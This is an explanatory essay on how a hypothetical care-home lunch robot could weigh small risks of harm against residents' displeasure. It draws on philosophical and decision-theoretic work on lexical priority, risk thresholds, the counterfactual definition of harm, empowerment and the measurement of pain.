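An absolute rule is easy to apply when the robot knows which actions break it, but the robot rarely knows for certain. Almost every action carries some chance of injury. Even if the robot waits, Cleo might get tired of standing and fall. So a robot that must never injure anyone needs to know how much risk is too much, and so does a robot that ranks safety above everything else.

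### When tiny probabilities decide

One day the robot can't squeeze past. Its software estimates a 0.01% chance of a fall if it waits and 0.02% if it sounds the horn. Under strict priority levels, the robot has to wait, because displeasure counts only when the risks of a fall are tied. Waiting causes 20 points more displeasure than the horn (90 against 70) and prevents one fall in every 10,000 meals. That is 200,000 extra points of displeasure for each fall prevented, equivalent to putting 2,000 people at the worst point on the scale. The robot would still wait if the extra displeasure were a thousand times higher.

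Most people accept small risks of death for minor benefits. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith gives the example of driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, when the drive has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. A person who put lives strictly above headaches would have to stay at home, no matter how many friends had headaches. Smith points out that if we take every remote possibility of death seriously, every choice becomes a matter of life and death, and the headache no longer affects the decision.

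### The continuity axiom

Strict priority has this effect because it violates the continuity axiom. The axiom requires that, for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

For the lunch robot, the three outcomes could be squeezing past safely (15 points), sounding the horn (70) and knocking Cleo over (110). On the designers' original scores, trying to squeeze past is as good as sounding the horn when the chance of a fall is 58%, as worked out earlier. A penalty weight of 2,700 lowers that balance point to just under 2%. A larger penalty would lower it further but never remove it, whereas strict priority leaves no balance point.

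People who say that nothing outweighs a life still drive to the pharmacy. This is evidence for the axiom, because it suggests that they have a balance point. But Martin Smith doubts that every reasonable set of values must satisfy the axiom, since many people think that nobody should risk a severe outcome for a minor benefit, whatever the probabilities.

*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) keeps most of expected value theory but allows theories that prohibit certain trade-offs to violate continuity. This isn't incoherent, because an ordering with strict priorities can still be complete and transitive. The dealer who took 30 cents from the stamp collector therefore couldn't exploit it in the same way. But without continuity, the robot may have to wait because of a difference of 0.01 percentage points.

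### Ignoring small risks

A probability cut-off, like the 1% limit mentioned earlier, avoids that result. The robot ignores the 0.01% and 0.02% chances of serious harm because both are below the limit, so it compares only the displeasure and sounds its horn.

But the same cut-off also lets the robot squeeze past Cleo at a risk of 0.2%, and it does so on every trip. If the trips are independent of each other, the chance of at least one fall in 500 of them is:

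1 − 0.998^500 ≈ 0.63

If somebody blocks the corridor at all three meals each day, the robot makes 500 such trips in less than six months. Over those trips, it has a 63% chance of knocking someone over, although its software ignores the risk on each one. The combined risk passes 1% on the sixth trip.

The result also depends on how the designers divide up the outcomes. A 1.2% chance of a fall is above the cut-off, but if the software lists falls to the left and falls to the right separately, at 0.6% each, it ignores both. Martin Smith raises a related problem with a pile of 10 million pills, one of which is poisoned while the rest cure headaches. With a cut-off of 1 in 5 million, the chance of poisoning is small enough to ignore, so someone is allowed to give a friend a pill from the pile. But each pill has only a 1 in 10 million chance of being the one given. If we list each pill as a separate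 outcome, they all fall below the cut-off and no outcomes are left to base the choice on.

Smith proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. Picking the poisoned pill would be no more abnormal than picking any other, so nobody could ignore that risk, however large the pile. This fits the example well, but a robot would need a way to judge abnormality, and a record of how often residents fall doesn't provide one.

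The software must also be able to reconsider risks it has ignored. In a version of one of Smith's calculations, the cut-off is 0.1%. As the robot approaches, there is a 99% chance that Cleo stands steady, a 0.99% chance that she wobbles and recovers, and a 0.01% chance that she falls, which the robot ignores. Then its camera shows that she isn't steady. This rules out the first possibility and raises the chance of a fall to 1%, ten times the cut-off. If the software had deleted the fall from its model, it couldn't have calculated this new chance. Smith therefore keeps every outcome in the model and applies the cut-off again whenever new evidence arrives.

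Barrington, who defends absolute rules for machines, multiplies the seriousness of a violation by its probability and then rounds the result. If the designers round to the nearest 0.01 expected falls, a 0.4% chance of knocking over one resident becomes zero, but a 0.4% chance of knocking over ten residents stays at 0.04. A 1% cut-off on probability would ignore both. Rounding also sometimes lets the robot accept a slightly higher risk to avoid displeasure. Risks of 1.1% and 1.2% of knocking over one resident both round to 0.01, so the robot can choose whichever action causes less displeasure. Rounding doesn't solve the problem of the 500 trips, though, because the risk on each trip still rounds to zero.

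### Two permitted actions, one forbidden pair

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used the way that small risks add up to argue against theories that forbid some kinds of action whatever the consequences. (This is Michael Smith, not Martin.) They considered three ways for such a theory to handle risk, as Lee-Stronach explains:

- If it forbids every action that might break a rule, it forbids practically everything.
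- If it forbids only actions that are certain to break a rule, it permits practically everything.
- If it forbids actions above some threshold of probability, it can contradict itself.

Lee-Stronach illustrates the contradiction with a doctor who must never harm a patient. She has two patients, and any drug she gives has some chance of harming the patient who takes it. For each patient, the chance is below the threshold, so she ought to treat each one. But the chance of harming at least one is above the threshold, so she ought not to treat both.

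The lunch robot could face the same contradiction in a single afternoon. With a threshold of 1%, it is allowed to squeeze past Cleo at a risk of 0.6%, and later to squeeze past Ben at the same risk. But the two trips together carry a risk of about 1.2%, so it is not allowed to do both.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extends the argument to any theory that puts one concern strictly above another, which includes a robot's priority levels. He thinks a threshold violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". Under this principle, if each of two actions is right whether or not we do the other, then it is right to do both.

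The words "whether or not" are essential. A bomb-disposal expert might be able to disarm a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but cutting both would set it off. Cutting the red wire is right only if she doesn't cut the blue one, so the principle doesn't apply. The robot's trips are different, because squeezing past Cleo doesn't make squeezing past Ben more dangerous.

Huemer proposes giving up strict priority and using what amounts to a penalty weight. That treats 500 small risks consistently, but enough cold lunches can still outweigh the risk of a fall.

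### Who bears the risk?

A defender of thresholds can reply that the doctor's dilemma adds up risks to different people. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) argue in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* that a threshold avoids the contradiction if the rule is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. Cleo and Ben can each object to a personal risk above 1%, but neither bears more than 0.6%, and no one bears the combined 1.2%. The robot may therefore make both trips.

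The reply doesn't help if Cleo is in the way every time, because she then bears all 500 risks. Lee-Stronach adds that the reply works if the robot owes separate duties to Cleo and to Ben, but that the combined risk matters again if the robot has a general duty not to injure anyone.

Huemer's more serious objection is that a limit on the risk to each person can favour much greater harm if the victims are chosen at random. In his example, the limit is 10% and a soldier can end a war in two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The limit forbids the shooting but allows the destruction of the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying. Similarly, in a care home with 200 residents and a limit of 1%, the robot couldn't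 take a 1.1% risk of knocking Cleo over, but it could knock over one resident chosen at random, since each would bear a risk of 0.5%. A limit for each person is therefore useful only if there is also a limit on the total risk to everyone.

### Making minor harms count for less and less

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) defends absolutism while keeping all of orthodox expected utility theory. As Martin Smith describes the approach, each additional minor harm counts for less than the one before, and the total never exceeds a limit. If the first headache counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/4, and so on, the total never reaches 2. A death that counts as 2 is then worse than any number of headaches, although no value is infinite.

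The lunch robot's designers could count the first cold lunch as 25 points, the second as 12.5, and so on, so that the total always stays below 50. If they count a fall as 5,000, a 1% chance of a fall counts as 50. Avoiding any number of cold lunches then can't justify a risk of 1% or more. This gives the designers a threshold without making the robot ignore smaller risks.

The contradiction can still return, however. Each of two trips carries a 0.6% chance of a fall, which counts as 30, and waiting would leave two residents with cold food, which counts as 37.5. If the robot considers each trip separately, it squeezes past both times. The result changes if it considers the two trips together:

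| Plan | Risk of falls | Cold lunches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past twice | 60 | 0 | 60.0 |
| Squeeze past once, wait once | 30 | 37.5 | 67.5 |
| Wait twice | 0 | 46.9 | 46.9 |

Waiting twice is now best, because the third and fourth cold lunches add so little. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that the defence works only with a principled account of whether we should judge single actions or whole sequences, and he devotes a chapter of his thesis to finding one. Martin Smith also objects that the method gives more weight to some people's well-being than to others'. The fourth cold lunch counts as about 3 points and the first as 25, even though the fourth person's lunch is just as cold as the first's.

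Lee-Stronach also argues that the problem of risk is unavoidable only for theories that forbid an action regardless of the alternatives, and that few existing theories, if any, do so. The rule "Never push past a resident" forbids an action in this way if its designers mean it literally, but a ranking rejects squeezing past only when another option ranks higher.

### A risk budget

Designers can choose a period and limit the total risk within it, even before philosophers agree on how to judge sequences of risky actions. Each action then uses up part of this risk budget. The vehicle planner described earlier caps the risk of each trajectory, whereas a budget would cap the total risk over, for example, a year of driving.

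If the care home accepts a 1% chance that the robot knocks anyone over in a year, the robot can squeeze past five times at a risk of 0.2% each, or 500 times at a risk of about 0.002% each. If it squeezed past at every meal at the 0.2% risk, it would use up the year's allowance on the second day and have none left when Ana's diabetes made a late lunch dangerous. To save the allowance for the trips that matter most, the robot has to predict how often such emergencies will occur.

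Barrington suggests something similar for absolute rules. The rounding could become finer as an agent takes more risks, so that the agent couldn't split one forbidden risk into a hundred permitted ones.

Huemer considers a limit on the total risk from a sequence of actions and rejects it, mainly because criminal courts couldn't stay within it. Even if courts convicted people only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the permitted risk, millions of trials would almost certainly exceed the limit. A robot manufacturer would have the same difficulty. At a 0.002% chance of a fall per trip, a million trips would lead to about 20 falls, so the chance of at least one is almost 100%. For a large fleet, a budget makes sense only if it is set as an expected number of falls.

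Huemer also asks whose past risks should count. If each jury counted only its own, one might convict a defendant when it was 95% sure of guilt, while another that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent might have to be 99% sure. Similarly, if each robot had its own budget, Cleo's safety would depend on whether she met a robot that had used up its budget or one that had just arrived. If the robots shared a budget, trips on the ground floor could stop a robot upstairs from squeezing past anyone.

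These are strong objections to a moral theory about what individuals may do, but they matter less to a care home, which is responsible for all its robots and can set one total for the building. The home still has to decide how many falls a year are acceptable.

### Could the robot defend its choice afterwards?

A robot with a limit on risk checks how likely a harm is before it acts. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, implement a different test in software. The test is hypothetical retrospection, devised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which we imagine each possible result of an action and ask whether we could then defend having chosen it. A bad result doesn't make a choice indefensible, because we judge the choice only by what we knew when we made it. Hansson avoids the word "regret" because people often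 regret choices over things they couldn't have known.

In his example, someone can take an apple or toss a coin. Heads wins a holiday in Hawaii and tails wins nothing.

| Choice and result | Probability | Looking back | Defensible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the apple | 100% | Gave up a good chance of something far better | No |
| Tosses the coin, wins the holiday | 50% | Got the best possible result | Yes |
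| Tosses the coin, wins nothing | 50% | Had a good chance of something far better than an apple | Yes |

Tossing the coin is defensible however it lands, so the procedure recommends it.

The software reaches this answer by comparing each result of one action with each result of the other. A result counts against a choice only if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did the choice turn out worse than the alternative?
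2. Did it also have worse prospects when the person made it?

Losing the coin toss is worse than having an apple, but choosing the toss is still defensible because it had better prospects. Taking the apple is not defensible when compared with winning the holiday, because the apple is a worse result and had worse prospects. If no action is defensible after every result, the software picks the action with the highest total probability of a defensible result.

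Hansson doubts that we can say how many apples a holiday is worth, since 1,001 apples may be no more tempting than 1,000. Kolker and colleagues therefore put the holiday in a higher "utility class", where any gain outweighs every gain in the class below.

They tested the software on an automated library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the library's data show that everyone else on the course borrowed the same book. Recommending it would raise the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but it would use the other students' data, and there is a 5% chance that they would find out. When a pass counted as 1 and discovery as −1, the software recommended the book, which had an expected value of 0.49, against 0.30 for making no recommendation. When discovery counted as −5, the expected value of recommending the book fell to 0.29, and the software made no recommendation. It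 also made none when the team gave a value only to passing but added a rule against misusing data.

The lunch robot's choice depends on how its designers classify a fall. If they use only the original displeasure scores, the robot squeezes past Cleo. Even after a fall, it could justify this by citing the expected totals, which were 16.9 for squeezing past and 70 for the horn. On a single scale, the action with the best expected score always passes the test, so the procedure adds an explanation but doesn't change the choice.

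Adding the rule "never knock a resident over" doesn't change the robot's choice either. The robot can no longer defend squeezing past if Cleo falls, but it can in the other 98% of cases. It can never defend waiting or sounding the horn, because squeezing past could be expected to cause much less displeasure. So the robot squeezes past, which has a 98% chance of being defensible. In this procedure, a rule against a harm has little influence when the harm is rare.

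If the designers put falls in a higher utility class than displeasure, the robot sounds its horn. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that a higher class takes priority however small the probability. They point out that giving up one apple for an even chance of a holiday is easy to justify, but giving up an apple every day for a tiny chance of a holiday is much harder. They conclude that expected utility must play some part in the decision, even though utilities are hard to estimate.

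## What counts as harm, and how does it differ from displeasure?

The lunch robot's scores measure displeasure, but its designers added penalties, limits and rules to prevent harm. A fall involves both, since it hurts Cleo and leaves her worse off. Other events involve only one, and a robot that avoids displeasure may cause harm, or avoid harm but cause displeasure.

### One without the other

A flu injection makes Ana's arm sore but leaves her better off overall, because it protects her from a serious illness. Suppose a stranger hacks a robot's camera and watches Ben in his bedroom, but does nothing with what he sees. Ben never finds out, so he feels no displeasure, yet the stranger has harmed him, at least if privacy is part of a good life.

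A robot that tracked only displeasure would have no reason to secure its camera against a watcher nobody would notice. It might also hide bad news from residents or keep them sedated. It could still make the right choice about the injection if it looked far enough ahead, because the flu would cause more displeasure than a sore arm. But looking ahead wouldn't help Ben, because what happens to him never causes any displeasure.

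A robot that tracked only overall harm would make a different mistake. Suppose the nurse has a cream that numbs the skin. Ana is better off with the injection than without it, whether or not the nurse uses the cream. Neither option harms her overall, so the robot would have no reason to fetch the cream.

### Frustrated preferences

Designers could instead judge an outcome by how much it frustrates people's preferences. This handles both cases, because Ben would prefer that nobody watched him, whether or not he knew about it, and Ana prefers a sore arm to the flu.

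In machine ethics, the case for using preferences is partly practical. A robot can't observe how bad an experience feels, but it can ask residents what they want and watch what they choose. The CP-nets described earlier rely on such preferences. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) likewise uses a utility function that describes a person's own preferences to measure how well off she is. The moral argument is that designers who use residents' preferences don't have to decide for them what makes a life go well.

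But people can want things that are bad for them, often because they lack information. Ana, who is allergic to nuts, might want a biscuit without knowing that it contains them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) mentions a child who wants ice cream, and suggests that we may use the parent's view of how well off the child is. That is sensible for a child, but in a care home somebody would have to decide which residents the robot may treat the same way.

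We also can't tell what the robot is responsible for just from whether a preference was frustrated. If a power cut in the kitchen makes Ben's lunch cold, that frustrates his preference just as much as a slow robot would. To tell whether the robot harmed him, we have to compare his situation with another one.

### Worse off than otherwise

The most widely accepted definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event harms someone overall if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur, meaning the one that otherwise differs least from ours.

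*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) lists five serious objections to this account, two of which matter most for robots. One is pre-emption, where something else would have caused the same harm. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack didn't harm him.

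Beckers and colleagues describe a military version. A drone bombs a refugee camp after mistaking it for a nearby camp of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The refugees would have died anyway, but the drone still seems to have harmed them.

The other objection is that the account confuses harming people with failing to benefit them. Batman thinks about giving his partner Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, but Batman hasn't harmed him. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) treats such cases as one of the account's most serious challenges. The lunch robot would face such cases every day, because it could always bring Ana a second dessert. Under this account, if the robot had an absolute rule against harm, it would break the rule whenever it didn't bring her one.

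Bradley concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it with better-behaved concepts. Lawmakers can't easily do without it, though. Beckers and colleagues found more than 25 references to harm in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act.

### Comparing the outcome with a default

Beckers and colleagues think that a better theory of causation can rescue the concept. Under their definition, an action or event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

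1. The outcome is worse for her than a default level of well-being.
2. This action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition deals with Batman's heart attack. Under the simplest test of causation, the heart attack caused his death only if he would have lived without it, and he wouldn't have. Halpern's definition of causation, which the team use, also lets us hold some facts fixed while we change the event. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and harmed him.

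The first condition rules out harm in the golf clubs example. Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so the default is not having them, and he is no worse off than that. The default would be different if Batman were a professional golfer who had bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, at the start of every season. Similarly, a waiter who gets no tip is worse off than the default in the United States, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

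The team give no general method for choosing the default, and they count this flexibility as a strength. For example, people may disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life because they assume different defaults. Identifying those defaults clarifies the dispute but doesn't settle it, and a robot's designers have to choose one before the robot can act.

The result also depends on which alternatives we list. In another of the team's examples, a driverless car detects a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, the crash would have injured him much more severely. The manufacturer can say that the car harmed Bob but that the only alternative was worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved around the obstacle. The software had excluded this option because it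 allowed drivers 10 seconds to react and the crash was 8 seconds away. If Bob is right about his driving, adding the option removes the manufacturer's excuse.

### Equal recovery rates, unequal harm

Richens and colleagues keep the counterfactual comparison and turn it into a measure. They compare the person's utility with what it would have been if the machine had taken a default action:

harm = max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the actual action)

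The machine predicts an action's harm by averaging the harm across all possible outcomes. The harm in each outcome can't be less than zero, so a benefit in one outcome doesn't cancel a harm in another.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

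| Share of all patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80% | 80% |
| Recover but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die but would have recovered untreated | 0% | 10% |

A robot that ranked the treatments by survival alone would be indifferent between them, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1. This preference makes sense by their measure, because with no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2.

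A machine can account for harm by multiplying it by a number called harm aversion and subtracting the result from the expected utility. Treatment 1 scores higher whenever harm aversion is above zero. The team also applied the method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on clinical trial data. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

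They also proved, under fairly weak assumptions, that an objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes can't reliably avoid needless harm. For any such objective, the environment could change so that the highest-scoring action causes more harm than another action that is at least as good for the person. A robot's ranking would therefore have to depend on what would have happened otherwise, much as the robot nanny's had to depend on who pushed the child into the water.

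### Replies and counterexamples

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, agree that Treatment 1 is less harmful, but they calculate that it harms 16% of patients, while Treatment 2 harms 20%. They take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with all the alternatives. Treatment 2 causes the deaths of 20% of patients, including those whom the disease would have killed anyway. Under Treatment 1, 20% of patients also die, but Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them, or 16% of all patients, if the effects of the two treatments are independent.

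One objection is that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues can answer that their machine weighs harm against utility, and would choose Treatment 2 over no treatment if its harm aversion were below 3. But they used values of 10 and 100 for the drug model, and with those values the machine would choose no treatment over Treatment 2. They can also change the default to Treatment 1 if clinical guidelines require it, which makes doing nothing harmful by comparison.

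Richens and colleagues give their own counterexample, against the causal definition. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Under the causal definition, we may hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. If the officer had then tried, the second wouldn't have fired either, and the soldier would have lived. So the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, even though he couldn't have saved him.

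Their own measure avoids this result, but to handle pre-emption they have to choose which chains of cause and effect to include. Beckers and colleagues complain that this lets the modeler tailor the answer. Both definitions leave important choices to the modeler.

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raise a more recent objection that applies directly to preference orderings. They show that comparing treatments by the number of people each harms can produce a circular ranking. Their example uses three invented options for tuberculosis, with the possible results ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

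| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one-sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the rest |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a change helps at least as many people as it harms will end up prescribing weak antibiotics, even though at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment.

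The circle arises because the doctor counts patients but ignores how much each one gains or loses, and because she uses a new baseline for each comparison. Richens and colleagues propose a score that includes the size of each harm. With one fixed default, it gives each option a single number, so the options can't form a circle.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. This also gives a transitive ranking, but it can't distinguish the two treatments with equal recovery rates. The ranking depends on the distances between outcomes. One set of utilities puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, while another reverses the order.

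Their strongest point is that nobody can observe what happens to the same patient both with and without a treatment, so a trial can only estimate a range for how many people the treatment harmed. The lunch robot's designers would have the same difficulty, because once the robot has sounded its horn, nobody can check how Cleo would have felt if it had waited.

### Does waiting harm anyone?

Suppose, for simplicity, that the residents' displeasure scores measure how badly off they are. The table gives the total expected harm of each action to the three residents, in points.

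| Baseline | Wait | Sound the horn | Squeeze past |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot waits | 0 | 30 | 1.4 |
| The robot sounds its horn | 50 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Lunch on time, with everyone at 5 | 75 | 55 | 1.9 |

If the baseline is waiting, waiting harms nobody. If the baseline is sounding the horn, waiting harms Ana and Ben by 25 points each, because their food would have come sooner, but it doesn't harm Cleo, whom the horn would have frightened. If the residents are entitled to lunch on time, waiting harms all three by 25 points each.

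A robot that minimised expected harm would choose a different action in each row. In the first two rows, it would take the default action, which cannot cause harm because it is the same as the baseline. Choosing such a default therefore determines what the robot will do, unless designers weigh harm against something else. The robot could, for example, multiply harm by its harm aversion, add total displeasure, and minimise the sum. With waiting as the default, it would then squeeze past if its harm aversion were below about 52 and wait if it were above.

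Richens and colleagues point out that a shop clerk who doesn't hand over golf clubs harms a customer who has already paid for them. Waiting can therefore be harmful, even though it seems a natural default because it resembles doing nothing. The residents have presumably paid for lunch, which supports the third baseline. But a fair baseline doesn't solve the problem of small risks, since under this one the robot squeezes past Cleo because the chance of a fall is so small.

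### Refusing medicine and choosing risks

Suppose Ana refuses her evening tablet and a robot accepts her refusal. The robot might be harming her if the default is that she takes the tablet, but it harms nobody if the default is that she decides for herself. Hiding the tablet in her food would benefit her if only her health counts. It counts as harm only if her well-being includes control over what she swallows. The medication robot described earlier avoids the mistake of counting only health by giving autonomy its own score.

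Ben wants to walk up a steep path behind the care home. If he falls and breaks his hip, he will be worse off than if he had stayed indoors, and his consent won't make it hurt less. But consent affects who is responsible for the injury and whether the robot may try to stop him. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about Alice, whose software assistant manages her investments. She may mind losses that the assistant causes more than losses from her own decisions, for example if it overrides a bet that would have paid off.

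The default can also reflect a person's own standards. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can choose medication or surgery. Medication keeps him stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery either restores his health, with a utility of 1, or kills him, with a utility of 0. The probability that it kills him, *p*, is small.

| Patient's default | Harm from medication | Expected harm from surgery |
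|---|---|---|
| Full health (1) | 0.5 | *p* |
| Stable on medication (0.5) | 0 | 0.5 × *p* |

A patient who finds anything short of full health unacceptable should have the surgery, while one who is used to the medication should stay on it. Similarly, keeping Ben indoors might harm him but not a resident who dislikes walking. Relying on what people are used to is risky, because they also get used to bad conditions. After a year of cold lunches, Ana might no longer expect warm food, and a robot that took its default from her expectations wouldn't count cold food as harm.

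Beckers and colleagues also suggest that people accept higher risks from activities they consider part of normal life. Someone who readily drives to a pharmacy may object strongly to the same chance of death from a nearby factory's poisonous gas. If Ben has walked up steep paths all his life, the risk is arguably his to take. Cleo did not choose the risk of a fall that the robot imposes on her in the corridor, so that reasoning doesn't apply to her, even if both risks are 2%. The robot could ask her whether it may pass, but a resident with severe dementia may be unable to give informed consent.

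### Protecting people's options

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) propose guidance that doesn't require a definition of harm. The robot tries to preserve or increase the person's "empowerment", which measures how much her actions can affect what she will later perceive. Quanta Magazine (2017) contrasts this bottom-up approach with attempts to define ethical behaviour from the top down.

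In a simple world where actions have predictable results and Cleo can tell those results apart, her empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations she can bring about within a set number of steps. If she can reach eight rooms, her empowerment is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. If the robot blocks a corridor and leaves her with four, it falls to 2 bits. If she has fallen and can't move at all, only one situation is possible and her empowerment is zero. A robot designed to preserve her empowerment therefore has a reason not to injure her or lock her in, even if nobody has programmed it to treat these as harms.

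Salge and Polani use the same idea for the robot's own preservation and its response to people's actions, so it addresses similar concerns to Asimov's laws. The robot doesn't need to understand human language or conventions, and the method can work with many kinds of robot body. They demonstrated it in proof-of-principle scenarios rather than in a real setting such as a care home.

The measure leaves out most of what the lunch robot's designers were trying to count. A frightened resident can usually still go wherever she could before, so sounding the horn would count as little or no harm. Cold food wouldn't count either, nor would a stranger watching Ben through the camera, since that takes away none of his options.

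By this measure, either stopping Ben's walk or allowing it could count as harm. Stopping him removes options now, but a broken hip would remove more later, so the answer depends on how far ahead the robot looks and how likely he is to fall. The measure also doesn't account for which options people value, so access to eight storerooms counts for more than access to one garden. Some people also want fewer options. If Ben asked the staff to lock away his cigarettes, a robot that maximised his empowerment would have a reason to bring him the key.

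## How well can a robot measure one person's displeasure or pain?

The designers made up every displeasure score that the lunch robot uses. A real robot would have to estimate Cleo's 60 for the horn from what it can observe, such as her words, facial expressions or heart rate. That is hard enough for one person, and determining whether Cleo's 60 is as bad as Ben's 60 is a further problem.

### Adding up moments

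Many economists followed Pareto in relying on people's choices instead of trying to measure their feelings. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argue that choices are not enough on their own. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and has no preference between the toasters, so his choices don't reveal that one of them hurts him.

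Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels while it is happening. Remembered utility is the person's later judgement of the whole episode. Total utility is the sum of instant utility over the episode. The economist Francis Edgeworth had the same idea in 1881, when he imagined a machine that continuously plotted a person's pleasure, so that the area under the curve was their amount of happiness.

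Suppose Cleo rates her displeasure every minute from 0 to 10. After the horn she gives 8, then 4, then 0, which totals 12. If the robot waits instead, she gives 1 every minute for six minutes, which totals 6. If the designers count each of Cleo's points as 5 points on their own scale, they get the 60 and 30 in the robot's table.

Kahneman and colleagues set out three conditions for adding up moments in this way:

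1. Adding a neutral period, which feels neither good nor bad, doesn't change the total.
2. Improving a moment never makes the total worse.
3. Replacing part of an episode with something that has a better total improves the whole, whatever comes before or after.

They prove that these conditions hold if and only if we can rank episodes by

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the rating at time t and v is a function that turns ratings into values. It gives 0 for a neutral moment and never decreases as the rating improves.

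The third condition is hard for the ratings to meet. If a second blast of the horn feels worse because the first has already upset Cleo, her rating of the second has to reflect that. She also has to use the scale consistently, so that an 8 on Monday is as bad as an 8 on Friday. Kahneman and colleagues think the neutral point helps here, because people can recognise "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" much as they recognise "neither hot nor cold".

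The function v matters because Cleo's ratings may be in the right order but spaced wrongly. Suppose a rating of 1 stands for 1 unit of displeasure, a 4 for 2 units and an 8 for 3 units. The horn then totals 5 units and waiting totals 6, so waiting is now worse for her. The robot can add up the raw ratings only if every step on the scale represents the same increase in displeasure.

Adding up moments also shows that the designers' scale stops too low. They meant each score to include how long the experience lasts, but Cleo would reach the maximum of 100 after two minutes at 10 out of 10, and a fall can hurt for much longer. If a fall left her at 3 out of 10 for just over three hours, it would score about 2,760. Squeezing past would then be worse than the horn even with a 2% chance of a fall, so the robot would sound its horn without needing a penalty weight.

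### Choosing more pain

Few people would agree to rate their feelings every minute, and asking them afterwards can mislead the robot. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) showed this problem in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. They had 32 male students hold one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. For most of them, the extra half-minute still hurt, but less.

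The students then chose which trial to repeat. 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. In a second experiment, 24 of 37 chose the longer trial.

In the first experiment, the students also used a dial to show their discomfort from moment to moment, on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, discomfort fell by at least two points as the water warmed, and 17 of those chose the longer trial. Only 5 of the other 11 did. On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but they still said that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall.

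Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule, under which people judge an episode by roughly the average of its worst and last moments. Among the 21 students, average discomfort was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If we take 8.5 as the peak, the rule gives 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. Adding up the discomfort at every moment instead makes the long trial worse, because it has another 30 seconds at an average of about 6.5.

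Hospital patients showed the same pattern. *Back to Bentham?* describes a study in which patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, a bowel examination. Their later ratings of the examination had almost no correlation with its length (0.03), but had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their peak and final discomfort. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but those patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant.

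In one experiment, people heard ten seconds of an unpleasant sound at 78 decibels, and also the same sound followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. They tended to prefer hearing the longer version again. If the lunch robot learned from Cleo's later ratings, it might therefore follow each blast of its horn with a quieter one, which would improve her ratings even though she heard more noise.

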